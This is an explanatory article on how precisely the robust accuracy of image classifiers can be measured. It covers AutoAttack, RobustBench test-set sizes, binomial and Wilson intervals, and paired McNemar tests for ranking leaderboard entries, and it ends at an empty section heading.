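# How small a difference in robust accuracy can be measured: test-set size, attack restarts and leaderboard ranks

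## How a robust-accuracy score is produced

Robust accuracy measures how well an image classifier withstands deliberate tampering with its input. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "deer" or "truck". A network can classify ordinary photographs well but fail on copies with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered copies adversarial examples, and over the past decade they have trained hundreds of networks to resist them. Papers and public leaderboards compare these networks by robust accuracy, usually printed to two decimal places, and often rank one above another on a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point. Whether such a small difference is meaningful depends on how the score is produced.

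### Perturbations and the definition of robust accuracy

A computer holds an image as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes and the field's usual test bed, each list has 3,072 entries. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, which an attacker adds to the first. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call a perturbation $\delta$ successful if it belongs to an agreed set $\Delta$ of allowed perturbations and makes the classifier choose a wrong class:

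$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y, \qquad \delta \in \Delta$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct class, and $f(x)_c$ the score that the classifier $f$ gives to class $c$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

The most common rule for $\Delta$ lets each number in the image change by at most $\varepsilon$ (the $\ell_\infty$ limit). On CIFAR-10 the usual value is 8/255, or eight steps up or down on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. A second rule, the $\ell_2$ limit, caps the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so a large change in one place means the others must be smaller. Researchers set both limits low enough that the correct class should stay the same. A robust accuracy can't be interpreted without its limit, because a larger $\varepsilon$ allows the attacker to make larger changes.

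Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. For $n$ images:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. An image scores 0 if the classifier gets it wrong under even one allowed perturbation. The zero perturbation ($\delta = 0$) is allowed, so an image the classifier already gets wrong can never count as robust, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images. With 10,000 test images, each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of the score.

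### Why the printed number is a bound

The definition is hard to apply because of the words "for every". Even if an attacker could change the 3,072 brightness values of a CIFAR-10 image only in whole steps, each could take up to 17 settings, and the number of combinations would have about 3,780 digits. Some methods avoid trying every combination, but Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Exact methods do not scale to networks of the size researchers now compare.

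Evaluators search for a successful perturbation of each image and count the images on which the search fails. The resulting score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a failed search may mean that the image is robust or that the search missed an adversarial example. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example that the search does find by feeding it to the classifier.

A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof, for one image and one network, that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. An image without a proof may still be robust, so the share of certified images is a lower bound:

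$$R_{\text{certified}} \le R \le R_{\text{attacked}}$$

The two bounds come close together only for networks trained to make proofs possible. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench includes one such network, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. The true value lies between the two, with 40 of 10,000 images undecided. The network's ordinary accuracy, however, is 44.73%, about half of what most other entries reach. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under attack of 93.96% on MNIST, an easier collection of handwritten digits. For most networks, certified accuracy is far below accuracy under attack, and RobustBench measures only upper bounds.

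A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound, and for some years each paper chose its own attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the popularity of the term "robust accuracy" to a paper by Madry and colleagues, who used it to mean accuracy under one particular attack with a fixed step size. Two papers could then both report "robust accuracy" but use attacks of very different strength. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks with one fixed procedure, and for all but one they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

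### The four attacks in AutoAttack

That procedure is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning for the network under test. Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient shows, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. PGD takes a step in that direction, moves the result back inside the allowed limit if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

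$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big)$$

In this formula, $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ is the move back inside the limit. Under the $\ell_\infty$ rule, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

Croce and Hein found that plain PGD depends heavily on the step size $\eta$. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and checks progress at set points. In a run of 100 iterations, the first three checks come at iterations 22, 41 and 57, and the rest follow at shorter intervals. APGD halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. The attack therefore searches widely over the allowed set at first and later refines the best point it has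 found.

The first attack in the sequence, APGD-CE, applies this search to cross-entropy, the loss that most networks use in training. If a network is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. One network of this kind still classified 79.67% of the images correctly after APGD-CE, but only 41.16% after the second attack.

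That second attack, APGD-T, uses a different loss, the targeted difference of logits ratio. Logits are the classifier's raw scores, written $z$, and the attack tries to lift one chosen wrong class $t$ above the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The subscripts $\pi_1, \pi_3, \pi_4$ denote the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so an overconfident network gains no protection from having large scores. APGD-T makes a separate attempt for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes, so 90 go untried.

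The third attack, FAB-T (Fast Adaptive Boundary, targeted), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, rather than raising the loss within a fixed limit. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within the limit. It also tries nine target classes in turn. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can catch networks that look robust only because their gradients are useless to an attacker. It changes randomly placed squares of the image, keeps each change that the classifier's scores show to be helpful, and stops after 5,000 tries.

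| Order | Attack | Attempts per image | Length of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD-CE | 1 | 100 iterations |
| 2 | APGD-T | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| 3 | FAB-T | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| 4 | Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The standard version uses these settings for the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits, with no restarts. A restart repeats the same attack on the same image from a new random starting point, and the image counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The guide to the *AutoAttack* software, by Croce and Hein (2020), also describes AutoAttack+, a version that needs more computation because it uses five restarts for each of three untargeted attacks. Some sources include the first attempt when they count restarts, so "1 restart" in a table or in code may mean a single attempt.

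### One image, then fifty

The evaluator first runs the classifier on an unaltered image, such as a CIFAR-10 photograph of a deer. If the classifier labels it "horse", the image counts as not robust and the evaluator doesn't attack it. If the label is "deer", APGD-CE starts from a random point within the limit and runs for 100 iterations. If it finds an altered version that the classifier doesn't label "deer", the evaluator records the image as broken and stops. Otherwise the evaluator tries APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack in turn, stopping if one succeeds. An image that withstands all 20 attempts counts as robust.

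The *RobustBench* software guide by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues includes the same calculation for 50 images, with a shortened sequence of two attacks. The classifier got 46 of the 50 right before any attack. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of those, leaving 27. An untargeted version of the full sequence's second attack fooled it on one more, leaving 26, for a robust accuracy of 26/50, or 52%. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, under all four attacks, the same network scores 59.53%. The full sequence is a harsher test, so the 50 images in the example must have been more difficult than average.

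An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, so the combined score can be lower than the score under any single attack. One network in Croce and Hein's tests correctly classified 59.09% of the images under APGD-CE, 33.61% under APGD-T, 31.19% under FAB-T and 64.22% under Square Attack. Its combined score was 29.35%, because the attacks did not all break the same images.

For most networks the later attacks add little. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is more?* (2025), added the attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a well-known robust network, APGD-CE succeeded on 28.6% of the images and APGD-T raised that to 32.2%. Adding FAB-T and Square Attack then changed nothing, at more than four times the computation. On a network with masked gradients, however, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. An evaluator who does not know in advance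 which kind of network they are testing therefore has reason to run all four attacks.

### RobustBench and its test sets

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that ranks robust image classifiers, mainly by AutoAttack. Its maintainers evaluate each model themselves instead of relying on the submitter's figures. They admit only networks that have usable gradients, always give the same answer to the same input, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because standard attacks tend to fail on other networks whether or not they are robust. They also accept results from other attacks, including adaptive ones, which are designed against a particular network. The leaderboard sorts models by best-known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any evaluation of the model. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets each have 10,000 images. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs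 in 1,000 classes, RobustBench uses a fixed set of 5,000, so each image accounts for 0.02 percentage points.

The 186 robust models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from four RobustBench rankings all date from 2018 to 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack, the method used to test them, the standard tool of the reference benchmark.

### Four reasons why a score could have come out otherwise

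- Other images: the test set is one selection from all the photographs that could have gone into it, and another selection would contain more or fewer images on which the model is robust.
- A harder search: additional restarts, longer attempts or a different attack may break images that survived, and can therefore lower the score but never raise it.
- Another random seed in the attack: starting points and the squares in Square Attack come from a random-number generator, so a second run with identical settings may break a different set of images.
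- Another training run: training involves chance as well, so repeating the same method produces a different checkpoint (one trained set of network weights) with a robust accuracy of its own.

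## Sampling error in a single model's score

If the test images are a random sample, a short formula using only the score and the number of images gives the size of the error that comes from the choice of images.

### The standard error of a share

Suppose a classifier is robust on a share $p$ of a very large population of photographs like the test images. An evaluator draws $n$ of these photographs at random and attacks each one. As before, each image counts as 1 or 0, and the score $\hat p$ is the average of these values.

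A single outcome has mean $p$. It lies $1-p$ above that mean with probability $p$, and $p$ below it with probability $1-p$. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of robust images has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the number by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and $p$ that chance produces:

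$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true value of $p$ is unknown, so evaluators use the measured score $\hat p$ instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the resulting standard error in parentheses beneath every language model score, along with the number of questions. The same advice suits image classifiers, since the formula doesn't depend on what the yes-or-no outcomes measure.

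With many images, the score follows a bell-shaped (normal) distribution around $p$, and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The usual 95% interval is therefore $\hat p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$. For a robust accuracy of 60%:

| Test images | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.90 | ±9.6 | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 512 | 2.17 | ±4.2 | 55.8% to 64.2% |
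| 1,000 | 1.55 | ±3.0 | 57.0% to 63.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | ±1.4 | 58.6% to 61.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | ±1.0 | 59.0% to 61.0% |

The sizes in the table all occur in practice. The two largest are the sizes of the RobustBench test sets, while *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used 512 images because its defence made each attack very slow. The error shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many images. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so a single score near 60% is precise to about ±1 point at best.

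In an example in the RobustBench software guide, a network scores 52% on 50 images, which has a standard error of 7.1 points. The same network scores 59.53% on the full test set, little more than one standard error higher. It is not unusual for a sample of 50 images to be that much harder than average, even allowing for the weaker attack in the example.

The standard error also depends on the score $p$ itself, through the product $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%. If a classifier gets 95% of images right, nearly every image gives the same outcome, so it makes little difference which ones the evaluator drew. On 10,000 images the standard error is 0.50 points at a score of 50%, but 0.22 points at 95%. An evaluator would need about 52,600 images to measure a robust accuracy near 50% as precisely as 10,000 images measure a clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered images) of 95%. A gain of half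 a point is more than two standard errors at that clean accuracy but only one at a robust accuracy of 50%, so researchers who judge both by the same standard will read too much into small gains in robust accuracy. The standard error changes little in the middle range, and is still 0.49 points at a score of 40% or 60%.

### The spread between batches in one evaluation

AutoAttack processes images in batches and logs how many it breaks in each, so a single log can show how much scores on small samples vary. The published log for a CIFAR-10 network called Robust Principles begins with a clean accuracy of 93.27%. The first attack, APGD-CE, ran on the 9,327 correctly classified images in 36 batches of 256 and a final batch of 111. It broke 53, 53, 55, 58, 45 and 55 images in the first six batches.

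Across the 36 full batches, the attack broke 53.3 images per batch on average, or 20.8%. The lowest count was 41 and the highest was 69. With the same network, attack and settings, an evaluator who tested only the batch with 41 broken images would have reported that 84% of the correctly classified images survived the attack, while one who tested only the batch with 69 would have reported 73%.

The formula predicts this spread closely. For 256 images and a success rate of 20.8%, the standard deviation of the count should be

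$$\sqrt{256 \times 0.208 \times 0.792} \approx 6.5$$

The standard deviation of the 36 actual counts is 6.4. Of these counts, 24 lie within one standard deviation of the average and one lies more than two away, compared with about 25 and two expected under a normal distribution. But any list of broken and unbroken images in random order, cut into batches, would show about the same spread, whatever the network. The log illustrates the size of sampling error, but we can't tell from it whether the CIFAR-10 images are themselves a random sample of anything.

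The formula fits the second attack in the log, APGD-T, less well. APGD-T broke an average of 9.9 images per full batch, with a standard deviation of 4.0, while the formula gives 3.1. A spread that wide would occur in about one in 80 random orderings. It may be due to chance, or the images that only this attack breaks may be clustered in the test set. The discrepancy involves 282 of the 2,220 images that the attacks broke.

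The network's robust accuracy was 71.07% at the end of the run. On the full 10,000 images, that score has a 95% margin of error of ±0.9 points, compared with ±0.5 points for the network's clean accuracy.

### Few images, or scores near 0 and 100%

The interval of ±1.96 standard errors assumes that the score is approximately normally distributed and that the measured $\hat p$ is close enough to $p$ to replace it in the formula. Both approximations fail if there are few images or if the score is close to 0% or 100%. For example, an undefended network often has a measured robust accuracy of zero. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, even if the attack was tried on only 100 images, which is too few to prove that the true robust accuracy is zero. If two images out of 100 survive, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative accuracies.

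Statisticians have several replacements. The Wilson interval contains every value of $p$ for which the measured score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error worked out from that $p$ and not from the measured score. Solving for the two ends gives, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

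The centre of the interval moves slightly towards 50%, as if the evaluator had added about four outcomes to the data, half of them successes (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and contains every $p$ that a two-sided test would not reject. It is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time, but this makes it wider. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of $p$ was before the test. With a uniform prior, which makes all values equally plausible, $k$ robust images out of $n$ give a Beta distribution for $p$ with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval is its middle 95%.

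For 100 images, the four methods give these 95% intervals, in per cent:

| Robust images out of 100 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50.4 to 69.6 | 50.2 to 69.1 | 49.7 to 69.7 | 50.2 to 69.1 |
| 2 | −0.7 to 4.7 | 0.6 to 7.0 | 0.2 to 7.0 | 0.6 to 7.0 |
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.6 | 0 to 3.6 |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such methods on simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They measured each method's coverage, which is how often its intervals contained the true accuracy. Normal intervals that should have had 95% coverage had only 92.5% with 100 questions, and less with fewer. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated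 coverage at every size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The normal interval's shortfall in coverage at 100 questions comes mainly from true accuracies near 0% or 100%. With 100 images and a true robust accuracy of 60%, its coverage, calculated from exact binomial probabilities, is 94.8%, close to the intended 95%. At a true accuracy of 2%, coverage falls to about 87%. Most robust networks score well away from both extremes, so the choice of interval matters less for them than for undefended networks or for tests with a perturbation limit so large that accuracy is almost zero.

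Researchers also use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of $n$ outcomes, with replacement, from the $n$ already measured, and measures the spread of the resulting scores. This does not solve the problem with small samples. If no image survived, every new sample contains only failures, and the interval again has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found the bootstrap's coverage too low, Anglin counts the basic version among the least accurate methods, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against it for fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software does not print any statistics for fewer than 15.

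Bowyer and colleagues see little reason to look for a number of items above which the normal interval becomes safe, since the better methods require nothing extra and are no worse on large samples. With 10,000 images and a score of 60%, the endpoints of the Wilson and normal intervals differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

### These images, or images like them

We have so far treated the test images as a sample, but everyone uses the same 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Robust accuracy can also be seen as a fact about a network's performance on those particular images. On this view, the network either is or is not robust on each image, and counting the images on which it is robust involves no sampling error.

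*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its score is exactly 50% in every run, but the binomial formula still uses a variance of 0.25 per problem and so gives a wide interval around a score that never changes. Ye considers the fixed benchmark the right target for reporting results on a published test set or comparing two models on the same problems. A robust classifier under a perfect attack would also have the same score in every run, since it would either always or never classify a given image correctly. Real attacks add errors, but these do not come from the choice of images.

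Some work on robustness explicitly adopts this reading. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses random sampling to certify each image, so it has a small chance of certifying one wrongly. The paper's appendix derives a lower bound on the certified accuracy of the test set itself. The bound accounts for certification errors but not for how accuracy would vary with a different set of test images.

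The opposite reading is at least as well established. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced a widely used training method, defines robust error as an expectation over an unknown data distribution. Under that definition, a score on 10,000 test images only estimates how a model would do on new ones. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accept that a fixed test set gives all methods the same conditions, but argue that the real basis for comparison is the distribution behind the test set.

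*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. In its example, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST leaves the choice between the two to the evaluator, who should state which one they used.

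Whether a robust accuracy needs a margin for sampling error depends on the claim. Saying that a checkpoint withstood AutoAttack on 7,107 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images needs no margin, but saying that the network is robust on 71% of such photographs needs one of ±0.9 points. Most researchers want to make the second kind of claim, or a stronger one about the training method, because classifiers are meant for images outside the test set. However, Miller describes the population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and the people who collected CIFAR-10 did not draw at random from any list of all small photographs. The margin covers how much the score would vary if someone repeated the same collection many times and the images differed only by chance.

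### When the formula gives too small an error

Even as an estimate for new images, the standard error is reliable only to the extent that the images are independent. Bouthillier and colleagues tested the binomial formula on ordinary accuracy by repeatedly redrawing the data for three classification tasks, including CIFAR-10. The spread in accuracy agreed well with the formula's prediction, though they add that correlated errors would make the true spread wider.

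Tests for language models show how much related questions can increase the standard error. In DROP, a reading test, many questions refer to the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may fail on all of them. Using a formula that allows for such groups, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points instead of 0.44. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes a test built from school mathematics problems, in which coverage of the ordinary interval fell from 99% to 54% as the questions came from fewer sources, while the interval's width hardly changed. A photo collection with several shots of the same animal would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Batch counts like those in the AutoAttack log would not reveal it, because in a shuffled test set the related shots end up in different batches.

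A study of a different kind of classifier suggests that robustness may be more sensitive than accuracy to the exact inputs. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) tested decision trees, which classify a row of measurements through a series of threshold questions. They made 100 versions of the test set from each of three public data sets (diabetes, breast cancer and RNA sequences) by shifting every row by a small random amount, and kept only cases in which accuracy stayed roughly the same. They could calculate the trees' robustness exactly, so none of the variation in robustness came from the attack.

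At the largest shifts, the gap between the best and worst of the 100 versions was typically 4 to 7 points for robustness and about 1 to 4 points for accuracy. On the diabetes data, for example, the robustness of an ordinary set of seven trees ranged from 63.0% to 70.1%, and its accuracy from 68.8% to 72.7%. The binomial formula gives nearly the same standard error for both scores, so it does not explain this difference. Robustness probably varied more because an attack succeeds on any row close enough to one of the thresholds, so a small shift can change whether an attack succeeds on a row without changing the classifier's answer on the unaltered row.

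These ranges do not estimate sampling error, because Calzavara and colleagues shifted existing rows instead of drawing new ones. The diabetes test set has only about 154 rows, so the formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points for robustness. The extremes of 100 random values usually lie about five standard deviations apart, which puts the standard deviation from shifting at only about 1.4 points. A new sample of patients would have moved the score much more than shifting did. On the RNA data, the ordinary classifier never scored above its original 68.6% at three of the four shift sizes, so shifting lowered robustness as well as making it vary.

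The formula also does not cover a change in the population from which the images are drawn. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 new photographs whose makers followed the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. People notice no difference between the two sets, yet accuracy fell for every model the makers tested. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) reports an ordinary network with an error of 8.9% on CIFAR-10 and roughly twice that on CIFAR-10.1. Sampling error could explain a gap of one or two points between sets of these sizes, but not one of about nine. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1 and other variants of CIFAR-10, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the original images tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants too.

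## Comparing two models on the same images

Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is the wrong way to decide whether one robust classifier is really better than another, especially when both were tested on the same images. For scores near 60% on 10,000 images, each interval extends about one point either way, so the two overlap unless the scores are almost two points apart. Very few neighbouring entries on a leaderboard would differ by that standard.

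### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The overlap rule is too strict even for classifiers tested on separate images. If each score has the standard error SE, the 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96 SE = 3.92 SE. But the variances of two independent scores add, so the standard error of their difference is √2 SE, and a gap of 1.96 × √2 SE = 2.77 SE is significant at the 5% level. For scores near 60% on 10,000 images, the overlap rule requires a lead of 1.92 points when 1.36 is enough.

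Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list the rule among common misreadings of statistics. In their example, two intervals run from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84. They overlap, yet a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two true values were equal. By convention, researchers call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

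If two classifiers are tested on the same images and the test set happens to contain more than its share of difficult photographs, both scores fall and the difference between them may hardly change. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exam results. A student who scored 60% last year may have had easier questions than one who scored 50% this year, but the same gap on a shared exam is better evidence that the first student is stronger.

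Suppose that network A is robust on 6,030 of 10,000 images and network B on 6,000, and that A is robust on every image where B is. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. But the networks differ on only 30 images, and A does better on all of them. If the networks were equally robust in general, a result this one-sided would be as unlikely as a coin landing the same way up 30 times in a row.

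### The two-by-two table

A paired comparison starts from a table that sorts the images by what happened to each network. These counts are invented, with the same two scores as before but a less one-sided result:

| | B robust | B broken |
|---|---|---|
| **A robust** | 5,920 | 110 |
| **A broken** | 80 | 3,890 |

Let $a$ be the number of images on which both networks are robust, $b$ the number on which only A is, and $c$ the number on which only B is. The scores are $(a+b)/n$ and $(a+c)/n$, so the difference between them is

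$$D = \frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

The 5,920 images on which both networks are robust cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, and the 3,890 on which neither is robust add nothing to either accuracy. The 0.3-point lead therefore comes entirely from the other 190, the discordant images, on which exactly one network is robust. Their share of the test set is $d = (b+c)/n$, here 1.9%.

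To find the standard error, give each image the value +1 if only A is robust on it, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is $D$. The square of each value is 1 for a discordant image and 0 for any other, so the average square is $d$. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which makes it $d - D^2$ for a single image. For the average over $n$ images:

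$$\text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{d - D^2}{n}}$$

In the example, this standard error is 0.14 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.03 to 0.57 points, so we can conclude that A is ahead. If we ignored the pairing and added the two variances, the standard error would be 0.69 points and the interval would run from −1.06 to 1.66 points. That interval includes zero, so we could not conclude that either model is ahead.

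Miller writes the paired standard error in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of outcomes:

$$\text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

The two formulas give the same result for yes-or-no outcomes. They reduce to the unpaired calculation when $\rho = 0$. If the two standard errors are about equal, pairing cuts the variance by the fraction $\rho$.

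For a lead of less than a point or so, $D^2$ is too small to matter, and the error depends almost entirely on $d$. On 10,000 images:

| Discordant share | Discordant images | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (unrelated networks, both near 60%) | 4,800 | 0.69 | ±1.36 |
| 24% | 2,400 | 0.49 | ±0.96 |
| 8% | 800 | 0.28 | ±0.55 |
| 2% | 200 | 0.14 | ±0.28 |

### McNemar's test

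The standard significance test for such a table is McNemar's test, introduced in 1947. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it for comparing two classifiers, citing a 1998 study in which Dietterich preferred it to a test that treats the two scores as independent.

The test asks whether the discordant images could have split as they did by chance. If the two networks are equally robust on the population of images, a discordant image is as likely to favour A as B. Given $b+c$ discordant images, $b$ then behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin, with mean $(b+c)/2$ and variance $(b+c)/4$. The distance of $b$ from its mean, in standard deviations, is

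$$z = \frac{b - (b+c)/2}{\sqrt{(b+c)/4}} = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A $z$ beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Some software reports $z^2$, which follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. $z$ is almost the same as $D$ divided by its paired standard error, except that the test leaves out the $D^2$ term because it assumes a true difference of zero. In the example, $z$ is 30/√190 = 2.18, for a p-value of 0.030.

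The exact form of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities instead of using the normal approximation:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

If $b = c$, the p-value is 1. For the 110 to 80 split, the exact p-value is 0.035.

Neither version uses the number of images on which the networks agree. A lead of 20 images, or 0.2 points on 10,000, can therefore be overwhelming evidence or next to none:

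| Split of discordant images | $z$ | p, normal approximation | p, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 0 | 4.47 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| 60 to 40 | 2.00 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| 210 to 190 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 510 to 490 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The 60 to 40 split is significant in one column but not in the other. Statisticians disagree about which version of the test to use in such cases. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false positive rates of five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a 5% level, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, so the test is stricter than it needs to be and misses real differences. The normal approximation's rate averaged 4.3%. It exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never above 5.4%.

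Fagerland and colleagues favour a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate did not exceed 5% in any of their scenarios. A far more complicated test that also uses the concordant pairs did only slightly better, so ignoring those pairs makes little difference. For the 60 to 40 split, the mid-p value is 0.046.

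Researchers use different tests. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant images and, for 25 or more, the normal approximation with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the lead before dividing. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both tests, because the correction makes the approximation as strict as the exact test. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing clinical AI models, notes that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. With hundreds of discordant images, the choice matters only for borderline results.

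### The six-image floor

The exact test sets a lower limit on the lead that can ever be significant. The most favourable case for a small lead is one in which every discordant image favours the same network. With $k$ such images and none on the other side, the sum in the exact formula has a single term, and the p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^k$:

| Split | p, exact | p, mid-p | p, normal approximation |
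|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5 to 0 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

If all the discordant images favour the same network, the exact test needs at least six of them to reach the 5% level. For a given lead, discordant images on the other side weaken the evidence. A lead of five gives a p-value of 0.125 if the split is 6 to 1, 0.18 if it is 7 to 2, and 0.78 if it is 105 to 100. A lead of fewer than six images therefore cannot reach the 5% level, however many images the two networks disagree on. The smallest lead that could be significant is 0.06 percentage points on 10,000 images, 0.12 points on the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, and 0.6 points on 1,000.

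The other two versions of the test have lower floors, five images for mid-p and four for the normal approximation, but they are less safe. If exactly four images are discordant and the networks are equally robust, all four will fall on the same side one time in eight, far more often than the nominal 5%. Five images would also be enough for a one-sided exact test, with a p-value of 0.031. Greenland and colleagues consider one-sided tests appropriate when the question is one-sided, such as whether a new method is better than the old one, but a reader comparing two leaderboard entries seldom has a direction in mind beforehand.

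Some leaderboard gaps are smaller than all of these floors. In April 2026, the 25th entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table had a robust accuracy of 61.56% and the 26th had 61.55%, a difference of one image.

A lead of six or more images is not always significant. When the lead is six, even one image favoring the other model makes the difference non-significant, since a 7 to 1 split has an exact p-value of 0.07.

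### The top two CIFAR-10 entries

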